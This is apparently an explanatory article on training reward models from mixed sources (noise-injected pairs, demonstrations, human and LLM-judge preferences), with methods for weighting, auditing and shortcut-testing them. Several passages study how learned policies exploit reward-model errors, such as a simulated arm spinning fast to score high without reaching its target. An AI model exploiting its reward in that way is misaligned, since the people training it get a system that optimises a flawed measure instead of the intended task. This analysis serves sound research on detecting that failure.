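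Researchers can estimate the effect by having two models judge the same pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair written by each model. If model X prefers its own answers in 60 percent of pairs and model Y prefers X's answers in 45 percent, the 15-point difference reflects the judges' differing preferences, since both judged the same answers. A few human verdicts on the same pairs would show which judge is further from human preferences.

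### Whether better judgements lead to better results

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a judge's choices improve an agent's results. One agent made four attempts at each task in a function-calling benchmark, a judge picked one attempt, and the benchmark's own program scored it. This score does not depend on the language models' labels.

| Who picks the attempt | Accuracy on the labelled pairs | Benchmark score |
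|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 50.7 | 49.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 66.5 | 52.1 |
| RRM-32B | 66.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0 | 55.1 |
| Always the best attempt | – | 61.5 |

Judges that were more accurate on the labelled pairs also picked better attempts, which suggests that the labels reflect real differences in quality. Qwen-Plus achieved nearly half of the possible gain over choosing at random.

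No people picked attempts in this test, so it can't show whether a model's judgements are as useful as human ones. It also measures only selection among finished attempts, and training is more demanding because the policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors. Metcalf and colleagues' design would suit a direct comparison that trains one policy on human labels and another on a model's labels for the same pairs, then scores both with a measure not used in the labelling.

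## Combining sources in one training run

A team training a door-opening robot may have one recording of an expert, a thousand pairs made by noise injection, and enough money for fifty human comparisons. It can combine them in three ways:

- Weighted sum: compute a separate loss for each source, multiply each by a chosen weight, and add them up.
- Pool: put all the pairs into one dataset and treat them alike.
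- Sequence: train on the cheap labels first and on the judgements afterwards.

This choice determines which behaviour gets the higher reward when the labels contradict each other. Otherwise, it mostly affects how fast the reward model learns.

### When noise and people disagree

Suppose a cloned policy glides smoothly past the door handle. Noise makes the arm jerk, and the jerky arm happens to catch the handle and open the door. Noise injection ranks the smooth clip first, while people rank the jerky clip first because it reaches the goal. The team has 1,000 noise-made pairs of this kind and 50 human ones. If the human pairs carry a share w of the total weight, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the jerky clip leads by

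lead = ln(w / (1 − w))

| Method | Human share w | Lead of the clip that opens the door |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, every pair counted once | 4.8% | −3.0 |
| Weighted sum, equal weight per source | 50% | 0 |
| Weighted sum, three quarters to people | 75% | 1.1 |
| Sequence, human pairs last | 100% in the last stage | Positive, if training lasts long enough |

Pooling the pairs weights each source by its number of pairs. With 1,000 noise-made pairs and 50 human ones, the noise-made pairs have most of the influence, and a batch of 64 contains about three human pairs. Drawing each human pair 20 times as often gives the two sources equal weight, but it also increases the influence of errors in the human labels. If five of the 50 labels are wrong, those five have as much influence as 100 noise-made pairs.

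Giving each source equal weight here produces a reward model that scores an open door and a missed handle the same, and no other weighting would make both sources right.

When the sources are used in sequence, the loss no longer includes the noise-made pairs once training on the human pairs begins, so the human labels eventually override the earlier ones where they conflict. If the model scores the smooth clip 4 higher after the first stage, it gives a human label favouring the other clip a probability of only 2 percent, and the first updates correct this quickly. The second stage can also erase useful things the model learned from the earlier labels, because both stages train the same network weights and the later loss has no term to preserve that learning.

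Many contradictions between sources are only apparent. Suppose instead that neither clip in the noise-made pairs reaches the goal. A reward that values smoothness, but values reaching the goal more, would agree with all 1,050 labels. The weights affect how soon training finds this reward, provided that the reward model can detect whether the arm reached the goal. If the camera doesn't show the handle, the model can't detect this, and the sources contradict each other again.

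### How much weight a source deserves

Differences in random error justify only moderate differences in weight between sources. In the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues, the value of a pair is proportional to (1 − 2e)², where e is the share of wrong labels. If 30 percent of the labels made by adding noise and 10 percent of the human labels are wrong, the values are 0.16 and 0.64, so one human pair counts as much as four pairs made with noise. Fifty human pairs would then count as much as 200 pairs made with noise, still far less than 1,000 such pairs.

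Giving the human labels a larger weight requires believing that the noise-made labels favour the wrong feature. The training labels alone can't establish this. A method that learns how far to trust each source, as TTP does for annotators, would favour the majority of the labels, which here come from noise. So someone has to decide that people are the authority on what counts as success.

### The ranking game with ten extra trajectories

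The ranking game tests a weighted sum on two tasks where imitation alone had failed: opening a door with a gripper and turning a pen in a robotic hand. To the usual pairs of expert and learner, Sikchi and colleagues added rankings over ten trajectories. They drew these at random from the replay buffer (the stored experience) of an agent that had trained on the true reward, and ranked them by that reward. The combined loss is

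L = α × L(expert above learner) + (1 − α) × L(offline rankings)

The list of settings gives the offline rankings a weight of 0.3, under a different symbol, so α was presumably 0.7.

The weight matters only in states that both parts of the loss cover. Take a state that accounts for 30 percent of the expert's visits and 10 percent of the learner's. With k = 10, its best score is 7.5 without offline rankings. Now add a poor offline trajectory that has a target of 2 and spends 40 percent of its time there. The best score becomes

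(α × 10 × 0.3 + (1 − α) × 2 × 0.4) / (α × 0.4 + (1 − α) × 0.4)

which is 5.9 at α = 0.7 and 3.7 at α = 0.3. The offline rankings can therefore drag down a state that the expert uses, and a high α limits this.

In a state that only the offline trajectories visit, α cancels, so the best score is the same for any α below 1. For example, the expert might go straight to the handle and turn it while the learner waves at the wall. In an offline trajectory with a target of 4, the arm rests on the handle without turning it. The best score for that position is then 4, which gives the learner an intermediate goal that neither its own behaviour nor the expert's provided.

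### Why the expert stays at the top

In these experiments, the expert always ranks above every offline trajectory. With evenly spaced targets, the ten offline trajectories would get targets of 0 to 9 and the expert would get 10. Without the expert at the top, the best offline trajectory would get 10 however mediocre it was, and the learner could earn full reward by copying it.

The anchor is also labelled by where its trajectories came from, so the label can be slightly wrong. The expert was an agent trained to convergence on the true reward, and the offline trajectories came from a training run of the same algorithm on the same reward. A trajectory from late in that run might be about as good as the expert's, but the label would still rank the expert's higher.

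Adding many rankings also makes them harder to fit, because the loss assigns a target to every state instead of comparing the totals of whole behaviours. Sikchi and colleagues drew random behaviours and targets and checked how many comparisons the best-fitting reward preserved. With many states, it preserved almost all of them, but the share fell as the number of rankings grew. Some of those random rankings may have been impossible for any reward to satisfy, so the test probably exaggerates the problem for rankings from a real task.

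### What solved the door and the pen

The ranking game with offline rankings was the only method tested that solved both tasks. The earlier imitation methods, most of which only rank the expert above the learner, failed even with more expert data. The ranking game with interpolated rankings also struggled after long training. In the videos, the policy trained without offline rankings often dropped the pen and couldn't open the door.

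Rankings alone were not enough either. T-REX, which fits a reward to a fixed set of rankings, did not come close to the expert's performance when it received the same kind of offline rankings with the expert ranked highest. In another test without the expert, it failed with 10, 20 and 50 rankings. The two sources therefore seem to complement each other, since the expert provides the target behaviour and the ranked trajectories indicate which behaviours are closer to it.

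The comparison doesn't separate all the possible causes. Sikchi and colleagues didn't run the plain ranking game, with neither interpolated nor offline rankings, on these two tasks. The successful version also trained on ten-step snippets of the offline trajectories. More importantly, the ten trajectories supplied new states as well as a ranking. A run with the same trajectories ranked at random would separate the effect of the states from that of the ranking.

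### The claim of robustness to 60 percent noise

The paper claims that the method is robust to at least 60 percent noisy preferences on the door task. If this meant that 60 percent of the labels were reversed, the offline rankings would be worse than coin tosses. The appendix describes the noise as flipping a percentage of the trajectory snippets at random, which has two possible meanings:

| Meaning of 60 percent noise | Wrong labels | Average target, better clip | Average target, worse clip |
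|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse 60 percent of labels | 60% | 4 | 6 |
| Replace 60 percent with coin tosses | 30% | 7 | 3 |

The averages are based on a target of 10 for the clip labelled better and 0 for the other. Under the first meaning, the rankings favour the worse clip, and it is hard to see how their order could have helped. Under the second, they still favour the better clip, and the result shows strong but believable tolerance to random error.

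Sikchi and colleagues suggest that the method is robust because the preferences only shape the reward and leave the expert optimal. This would explain why wrong rankings did little harm, as long as the noise left the expert at the top. But on the same task, the policy failed without any offline rankings, so the offline set must have helped. If most of its labels were reversed, the benefit probably came simply from including the ten trajectories, each ranked below the expert.

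Running the experiment with a fully reversed order would settle much of this. The result also comes from only one task, and the paper lists the method's inability to handle noisy preferences as a limitation. Until someone repeats the test with a clear definition, it is safer to assume the method tolerates about 30 percent wrong labels in an auxiliary source used alongside a reliable expert.

### Poor behaviour first, people second

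A sequence suits labels that are cheap and only roughly right. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, start with behaviour that is almost certainly bad and give every step of it the lowest possible reward. Their method, sub-optimal data pre-training (SDP), works as follows:

1. Record 50,000 steps of a policy that acts at random.
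2. Label every step with the minimum reward, such as 0.
3. Train the reward model to predict these labels, using the squared error.
4. Put the same steps into the agent's replay buffer and let the agent practise briefly on the pre-trained reward.
5. Collect human rankings of the new behaviour and continue with an ordinary preference method.

Without the fourth step, people would spend their first comparisons on random behaviour, which the reward model already scores low. SDP draws pairs for people from a set that excludes the original random steps, so every human label covers newer behaviour.

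Some of the labels are wrong, because an arm moving at random sometimes brushes the door handle and that step gets the minimum reward too. But the pre-training labels are not used in the later preference loss, so a few human rankings can raise the score for touching the handle. If training instead minimised a weighted sum of the two losses, the wrong label would keep pulling the score down. The minimum-reward labels also set an absolute level for the reward, which ranked pairs can't do.

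Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four preference methods, including PEBBLE and SURF, on nine simulated tasks. A scripted labeller supplied the rankings. In 23 of the 36 combinations, SDP significantly improved either final performance or learning speed, and it never made either significantly worse. Five runs per combination are enough to show that the gains are real overall, but too few to rule out small losses.

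They then tested SDP with 16 people. Seven trained a simulated pendulum to swing up, giving 40 preferences for each method, and twelve trained a cart to swing up a pole, giving 48. In both tasks, SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE alone in final performance or learning speed. Twelve of the 16 participants had a background in AI or machine learning, so the study is limited evidence about the general public, although performance did not differ significantly between demographic groups.

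The poor data can also come from a related task. In three tests, Muslimani and Taylor used recordings of partly trained policies from such a task, for example standing when the robot had to learn to walk. These policies scored 15 to 20 percent of what a fully trained one achieves. SDP did about as well with this data as with random behaviour on the target task. Some of the labels must have been clearly too low, since a robot has to stay upright to walk. This supports the idea that later human labels can make up for inaccurate early ones.

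Further tests on one walking task, in which a scripted labeller gave ratings instead of rankings, examined parts of the method separately. Pre-training the reward model and the agent's practice phase each worked less well alone than the full method. SDP did worse with 5,000 random steps than with 15,000 or 50,000.

### Demonstrations first, then preferences

When a training run combines demonstrations and preferences, the learner usually trains on the demonstrations first and is then fine-tuned on the preferences. A well-known example is *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which combined an expert's recorded play with comparisons that people made during training.

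Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, object that such a sequence can waste information. The reward model may forget something that only the demonstrations contain, or the policy may never make use of it if it explores too little in the first stage. Their method, LEOPARD, keeps every source in the loss throughout training. It converts each one into rankings:

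- A preference ranks one clip above another.
- A good demonstration ranks above everything the learner has done.
- A bad demonstration ranks below everything the learner has done.
- If somebody has ranked the demonstrations themselves, those rankings go in too.

The loss extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. For each behaviour i, the model computes the probability of choosing it from a set that contains i and everything ranked below it:

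P(i) = exp(βR(i)) / (exp(βR(i)) + sum of exp(βR(j)) over all j ranked below i)

The loss is the sum of −ln P(i). β expresses how reliably a source follows the reward, and it can differ between sources. If β = 1, a demonstration with a total reward of 3, ranked above three learner trajectories with total rewards of 1, 1 and 0, has P = 0.76. If only one behaviour ranks below i, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

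If this summed loss falls below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the reward model ranks every pair as labelled. The loss can't fall that low if the sources contradict each other. If one label puts A above B and another puts B above A, their combined loss is at least 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, which occurs when the model gives each ordering a probability of one half. A higher loss doesn't prove a contradiction, though, because many small losses can add up to the same total.

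### Why every demonstration has to beat the learner

A looser loss might only require that the learner's behaviour rarely beats the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues explain how this can go wrong. Suppose the learner waves at the wall, one demonstration shows an arm gripping the door handle, and a better one shows an arm opening the door. A reward model could give 5 to opening, 1 to waving and 0 to gripping. This ranks the two demonstrations correctly but wrongly rewards waving more than gripping. The looser loss is still nearly zero, because the probability of choosing one of the two demonstrations rather than waving is 98 percent.

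But the arm has to grip the handle before it can open the door. With this reward, gripping scores less than waving, so the learner may never get past the first step. In LEOPARD, the comparison between gripping and waving has its own term, with a probability of 27 percent and a loss of 1.31, so training has to raise the reward for gripping.

The looser loss also raises each demonstration's reward in proportion to how much the model already favours it, so a random preference at the start of training can reinforce itself.

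### LEOPARD's results

The LEOPARD experiments compare sources at roughly equal budgets. In HalfCheetah, for example, the learner received either 512 preferences, 8 demonstrations, or 256 preferences and 4 demonstrations. The table gives the true reward at the end of training, averaged over 16 runs. The last column shows results from the same mixture of labels used in the usual sequence, with inverse reinforcement learning on the demonstrations and then fine-tuning on the preferences. That column gives the best of four settings for each task.

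| Task | LEOPARD, preferences | LEOPARD, demonstrations | LEOPARD, half of each | Sequence, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,960 | 5,020 | 5,650 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 | 580 | 670 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −163 | −34 | −140 | −1,720 |
| Ant | 1,510 | 3,000 | 2,630 | −766 |

The mixture never beat the better single source by more than the random variation between runs could explain, and on two tasks its average was lower. Its advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which source will work. On Cliff Walking, where an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, a team that chose preferences alone would have ended up with −252, compared with 670 for the mixture. (These averages leave out extreme failures, which affected two of the 16 mixed runs and three of the runs with demonstrations alone.)

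Brown and colleagues replaced half of the good demonstrations with bad ones from agents trained to minimise the true reward. The result rose from 580 to 883 on Cliff Walking but fell from 5,020 to 2,870 on HalfCheetah and from 3,000 to 754 on Ant. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the bad demonstrations may have been so much worse than the learner that ranking them lower added little, while the good demonstrations they replaced would have shown the learner what to aim for.

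LEOPARD scored higher on every task than training on demonstrations and then preferences, but the order of training may explain only part of the gap. The demonstration method used in that sequence was already weaker on HalfCheetah, where it scored 1,790 with all eight demonstrations and no preferences, compared with LEOPARD's 5,020. The Ant results are more suggestive of an order effect, since the same method scored 1,780 with eight demonstrations and −766 with four demonstrations followed by preferences. The drop could come from forgetting or from having half as many demonstrations. Training with LEOPARD's own loss in two stages would isolate the effect of order.

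The experiments also can't show what happens when sources disagree about the goal. On three of the tasks, the same true reward produced both the demonstrations and the preferences. On Cliff Walking, the preferences came from a modified version of that reward, which gives partial credit for getting closer to the same goal. The simulated preferences contained random errors but did not favour a different goal. Tests with simulated preferences are common. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors.

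### How LEOPARD weights its sources

LEOPARD weights each source in proportion to the total length of its behaviours that rank above something else. On HalfCheetah, four demonstrations of 1,000 steps count as 4,000. Preferences arrive in eight rounds of 32, each comparing clips of 32 steps, so they count as 1,024 after the first round and 8,192 after the last. The demonstrations' share of the weight therefore falls automatically from 80 to 33 percent during training.

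Weighting each source by how much data it provides is sensible if the sources are about equally reliable per step. Early in training, the learner's clips are all poor and the demonstrations are the best guide. Later, preferences can distinguish between good attempts. Brown and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that someone with 1,000 preferences and one demonstration would probably care more about fitting the preferences. But the same rule would give 1,000 pairs made by adding noise more weight than 50 pairs ranked by humans. A team should therefore cap the total weight of any source that can easily produce many pairs before adding it.

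### Mixing progress, preferences and altered videos

Reward models for real robots increasingly train on several kinds of labels at once. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains on progress within a video and on preferences between videos, using successes, mediocre attempts and failures. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reuses *Robometer*'s labels and compares several reward models on robot data that was not part of their robot training. It uses two measures, each with a perfect score of 1: how well predicted progress follows the order of events in successful videos, and how well the model ranks attempts by quality.

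| Reward model | Progress in successes | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RoboReward | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| FIERCE | 0.96 | 0.66 |

These models differ in size, training data and underlying networks, so the table doesn't show how much the mixture of labels contributed. Tracking progress within a successful attempt and ranking attempts are separate skills, since another model in the comparison scored 0.95 on the first and only 0.47 on the second.

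The two kinds of labels can also conflict. Tan and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a misaligned connector towards a socket. The connector gets closer, which looks like progress, but is more likely to jam. Pulling back to realign it makes success more likely, even though it looks like a step backwards, much like a rewound video.

FIERCE therefore has separate outputs for progress and for the risk of failure. Its training loss is a weighted sum of five parts:

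- Progress within a video.
- Preferences between videos.
- Prediction of what the robot will observe after its next actions.
- Prediction of whether the attempt will fail.
- Ranking of two actions from the same simulated state by how often each leads to success.

Each recording trains only the parts of the model for which it has valid labels. A rewound video, or one paired with the wrong instruction, trains the preference part but does not count as a real failure. Otherwise, the model could learn from artificial labels that every backward movement leads to failure. During policy training, the reward is the gain in progress minus the predicted risk, plus a bonus or penalty for the verified outcome. The team must choose weights for these terms but can change them without relabelling anything.

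In tests on two real tasks, inserting a peg and stacking cups, policies trained with different parts of the system reached these success rates:

| Training reward | Peg | Cups |
|---|---|---|
| FIERCE, complete | 91% | 93% |
| Without the action ranking | 88% | 91% |
| Without the penalty for risk | 82% | 88% |
| Robometer | 80% | 86% |
| Without first adapting to the task | 77% | 85% |
| Without general training | 74% | 81% |

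Each figure comes from a single training run, and Tan and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. A difference of two or three points, like the one for the action ranking, could easily be due to chance. The two largest drops came from skipping a stage of FIERCE's training sequence, in which the model first learns from recordings of many tasks and then adapts to successes and failures on the target task.

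## Checking the rankings and the reward learned from them

A team that mixes sources needs to know how far to trust each one. A low training loss doesn't show this, because a reward model can fit wrong labels too. The team can compare the labels with carefully made ones, look for shortcuts, test the reward model on new behaviour, and train a policy. It makes sense to run these checks in that order, because training a policy takes the most resources and mixes the faults of every source.

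### Auditing a sample from each source

Draw 200 pairs at random from one source and have people label them carefully. They should see the full recordings and written criteria, but not the existing labels. If the existing label matches theirs on 170 pairs, the source is about 85 percent accurate. The 95 percent margin of error for a share p of n pairs is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which comes to 5 percentage points here. With 50 pairs it would be 10 points, and with 800 it would be 2.5.

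Even careful auditors mislabel some pairs. If they are wrong on 5 percent of pairs, independently of the source's errors, a source with 89 percent correct labels will match theirs on only 85 percent. The auditors should also be able to record ties, which the team counts separately. If a source's pairs were multiplied by cropping, the sample should contain one crop from each of 200 original pairs.

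The team should sample each source separately, and its close pairs separately again. Suppose the 200 pairs consist of 160 easy ones, of which 154 are labelled correctly, and 40 close ones, of which 16 are. The total number of correct labels is still 170, but the labels are right on 96 percent of the easy pairs and 40 percent of the close ones. The margin of error on the 40 percent is 15 points, so the close labels might be no worse than coin tosses, and the team should audit another hundred close pairs.

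Depending on the source, a pair may be close because the behaviours differ little in noise level or recorded score, or because the learner has almost caught up with the expert. Wang and colleagues counted a pair as hard if the two median scores differed by 1 point and as easy if they differed by 2 or more.

### Looking for a shortcut

Some features, such as a clip's length, jitter or playback direction, may predict the label on their own. One can test this by measuring how often a simple rule based on such a feature matches the labels. Suppose "the smoother clip wins" matches 97 percent of the labels that noise injection produced for the door robot. A reward model could then rank 97 percent of held-out pairs correctly without using any information about the door.

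The match doesn't prove the labels are wrong, since good attempts are often smoother, but the audit helps to show whether they are. If the careful labels put the smoother clip first in only 80 percent of the same pairs, the source has added a preference for smoothness. If the figure is also 97 percent, the source's labels may be fine, but the pairs can't separate smoothness from success.

The team then measures the reward model's accuracy on pairs where both clips are equally smooth, and on pairs where the jerkier clip is better. Accuracy far below 50 percent on the second set means that the reward model gives higher reward to smoother clips.

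Tien and colleagues showed why testing a learned reward on ordinary held-out pairs is not enough. Their 52,326 training pairs came from 324 trajectories at six noise levels, and the 1,770 test pairs came from 60 separate trajectories made in the same way. They also trained on a small set of 780 pairs. Besides feeding and itch scratching, they used Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm must reach a target. The last column gives the success rate of a policy trained on the true reward.

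| Task | Test accuracy, 780 pairs | Success | Test accuracy, 52,326 pairs | Success | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 93.9% | 4% | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 89.1% | 6% | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 86.9% | 0% | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Training on more pairs raised the reward model's test accuracy on every task, but only the feeding robot became much more successful. The test trajectories came from the same noisy policies as the training ones, so a shortcut that fitted the training pairs also fitted the test pairs. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the reward model relies on features that correlate with good behaviour but don't make it good.

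To find the shortcuts, the researchers measured how much the learned reward changed when each input changed slightly. In Reacher, it rose a little with the speed of the joints, which does not affect the true reward. Removing the joint angles and speeds from the input greatly improved the policy. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help the feeding robot, because its shortcut was the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which is necessary for the task. A shortcut test should therefore cover relevant features as well as irrelevant ones.

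In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds with planted shortcuts. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds, and the results depended mainly on how often the reward model learned the planted goal. With standard preference learning, the average return on a task with lava was 8.7 ± 12.8. Passing a shortcut test once is weak evidence that a method is reliable, because the same method can fail with another seed.

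Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ran a reversed test. A simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and for each task the larger cube had the same colour in every training pair. They then swapped the colours. These are the accuracies of ordinary reward models trained on one task each:

| Task and input | Colours as in training | Colours swapped |
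|---|---|---|
| Pushing, from positions and other state readings | 100% | 99% |
| Picking up, from state readings | 98% | 54% |
| Picking up, from images | 83% | 17% |
| Pulling, from images | 100% | 5% |

With swapped colours, the reward model for pulling chose the smaller cube almost every time, so it had learned colour instead of size. The pushing result shows that a perfect correlation in the training pairs doesn't always produce a shortcut, so the reward model itself needs testing.

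Hwang and colleagues' remedy is to attach a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger", and train the reward model to explain the ranking by whatever matches the reason. When they trained the model on picking and placing together from state readings, its accuracy on picking with swapped colours rose from 60 to 82 percent. It was still 78 percent when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. A program supplied these reasons, and people's may be vaguer or wrong.

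### Testing on behaviour the sources did not produce

Reversed pairs reveal only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. To find others, the team needs behaviour that did not come from any source in the training set, especially real failures and the learner's newest attempts.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. Its reward model scores robot videos from 1 to 5, and the error is the average distance from the correct score. Adding clipped videos and swapped instructions to the training data cut this error from 1.45 to 0.85 across the paper's benchmark. But on RoboArena's recordings, which include real failures scored by people, the error was 0.80 without the altered examples and 0.81 with them.

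The rest of the benchmark consists of successful demonstrations and altered copies of them, so most of the gain came on the same kinds of alteration as in the training data. RoboArena isn't a clean test of the altered examples either, because both versions of the model had also trained on other RoboArena recordings. Real failures from a robot that contributed no training data would be a better test.

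Averages can hide large differences between datasets. GPT-5's error was 0.81 across the benchmark, but 0.28 on one collection of robot recordings and 1.37 on another. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations of reward models predict later results better than average scores do.

The learner's newest clips should be compared with older ones as well as with each other, because pairs of new clips can't reveal a fault that all the new clips share. The Reacher policy, for example, learned to fold its arm and spin. Comparing a clip of the spinning arm with an earlier successful reach would show at once that the reward was wrong, while comparing two clips of spinning would show little.

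Tien and colleagues measured how much a learned reward's distance from the true reward depends on the behaviour used to test it. They used EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is zero when two functions are equivalent for choosing a policy. On the training behaviour for the feeding robot, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward (0.136) than one learned from clean labels (0.165). On behaviour from policy training, the noisy-label reward was further away (0.164 compared with 0.130), so choosing between the two on the training behaviour would have led to the wrong reward.

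Adding new behaviour to the training set doesn't always fix the problem. In each round of a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues took ten trajectories from the latest policy, ranked them against each other and against the older ones, and trained the reward model and policy further. After 50 rounds, test error was still very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

### Training a policy and watching it

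The final check is to train a policy on the learned reward and plot its learned return (the total reward the reward model gives it) alongside its success by a measure not used in the labelling, such as a sensor on the door's hinge. If the learned return rises while success falls, the policy is exploiting an error in the reward. Somebody should also watch the recordings, because the hinge sensor can't detect scraped paint.

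In Reacher, a learned reward scored the worse of two policies far higher. The policy trained on the learned reward had a learned return of 45.0 and a true return of −42.7, while a policy trained on the true reward had a learned return of only 3.4 and a true return of −5.6. Yet on the test pairs, the same reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach.

The learned reward's small error about speed became important only when the policy spun the arm much faster than in any recording. Suppose a reward gives 1 for reaching the target and 0.02 for each unit of joint speed. If recorded speeds never exceed 5, the error adds at most 0.1 and rarely changes a ranking. But an arm spinning at speed 100 gets a reward of 2 without reaching the target.

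A poor policy can result from failed reinforcement learning as well as from a bad learned reward. Comparing the learned returns of the new policy and a known good one can distinguish the two causes. In Reacher, the bad policy had the higher learned return, so the reward was at fault. In HalfCheetah with the largest training set, the new policy had a true return of 1,237, compared with 3,447 for the good one. Its learned return was also lower, at 191 compared with 816, which points to a failure of policy training. If no good policy exists, an expert's recordings can be used instead.

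As a remedy, Tien and colleagues penalised the policy for leaving the recorded behaviour, but performance got worse because the policy also exploited the classifier that computed the penalty.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that judging a reward by training a policy is expensive and noisy, since the result also depends on the algorithm, the network and the amount of computation. If human approval provides both the training labels and the final evaluation, the test also has the same weakness as scoring the policy with a scripted labeller's reward. For the door robot, at least part of the evaluation comes from the hinge sensor, which is independent of human approval.

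### How well held-out accuracy predicts the trained policy

If held-out accuracy reliably predicted how good the trained policy would be, most of this work would be unnecessary. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues tested whether it does on three simulated robot-arm tasks from the Robomimic collection. They saved reward models at different stages of training, along with the base model before any training on the task. They measured each model's error on held-out recordings, then used each to train policies to convergence. More accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83, and the researchers concluded that held-out accuracy is an effective signal of policy quality.

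Their tests on a real arm point the same way. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Benchmark error | Moving a toy | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 50% | 80% |
| Person | – | 75% | 90% |

This compares only two reward models, so it supports the simulated result without adding much to it.

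For language models, the evidence is less encouraging. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, compared 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 answers from a single language model. Accuracy on their benchmark had a 0.87 correlation with the quality of the picks. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Those with low benchmark scores tended to produce poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped little because they came from a different line of models than the policy or had trained on different prompts.

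Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two judging models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each judging model to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the average score on independent tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

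The judges' written reasons differed more than their verdicts. On one benchmark, 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with a reason that didn't match the reference, such as praise for bullet points where the real difference was empathy, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues see this as a cause of the collapse, which is plausible, but a comparison of two judges can't establish it. The percentages also depend on Gemini 3 Pro, which both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them.

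Several differences between the studies could reconcile these results. The robot study covered a wide range of accuracies, from an untrained model to a finished one, while Lai and colleagues compared near-equals. A narrow range weakens a correlation even if the underlying relation is the same. If a correlation r holds over the full range, and the spread of accuracies shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, the new correlation is

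r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²)

For r = 0.83 and u = 0.25, the formula gives 0.35. It assumes a straight-line relation with even scatter, so it is only a rough guide, but it shows how accuracy can separate bad reward models from good ones and still fail to identify the best.

Successive checkpoints of one reward model also tend to have similar faults, whereas reward models from different developers can have the same accuracy but quite different faults. The robot study also measured error on the tasks that the policies would practise. Those policies had already learned from demonstrations, so they may have strayed less from familiar behaviour. General benchmarks often don't test the tasks that a policy will practise. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for answers tailored to individual users, reports a much higher correlation with policy quality than other benchmarks achieve.

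Finally, accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but not every error affects training equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this for a simplified kind of policy. In the simplest version, training raises the score behind an answer's probability at the rate

probability × (reward − average reward)

Suppose a model gives a poor answer with reward 0 on 69 percent of attempts, a mediocre one with reward 0.5 on 30 percent, and an excellent one with reward 1 on 1 percent. The average reward is 0.16. Training reinforces each answer in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This gives 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the excellent one, so training favours the mediocre answer about twelve times as strongly. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer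 0, only the excellent answer scores above average, and training reinforces it alone. The error lowers the reward model's measured quality but helps the model learn the excellent answer faster.

A high reward for a poor answer that the model often gives does much more damage than a wrong reward for an answer it almost never gives. Shang and colleagues built versions of accuracy that account for this. These usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

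On this evidence, held-out accuracy is good enough to reject poor reward models. To choose among the rest, a team has to train a policy with each.

### An invented audit of a mixed dataset

The team and all the numbers in this example are invented. A team has 15,500 ranked pairs from four sources for a door-opening robot. It audits 100 easy and 100 close pairs from each source, then weights the two results by how common easy and close pairs are in that source.

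| Source | Pairs | Share that are close | Easy labels right | Close labels right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert above learner | 2,000 | 20% | 98% | 52% | 89% |
| Noise injection | 10,000 | 30% | 97% | 71% | 89% |
| Judging model | 3,000 | 20% | 96% | 61% | 89% |
| People | 500 | 50% | 96% | 82% | 89% |

The four sets of labels have the same overall accuracy, but their errors differ. The close expert-learner pairs come from late in training, when the learner had almost caught up with the expert, and their labels are little better than chance. Noise injection ranks the smoother clip first in 98 percent of pairs, compared with 88 percent for the careful labels. The judging model ranks the faster arm first in 75 percent, compared with 65 percent for the careful labels. The human labels favour neither smoothness nor speed.

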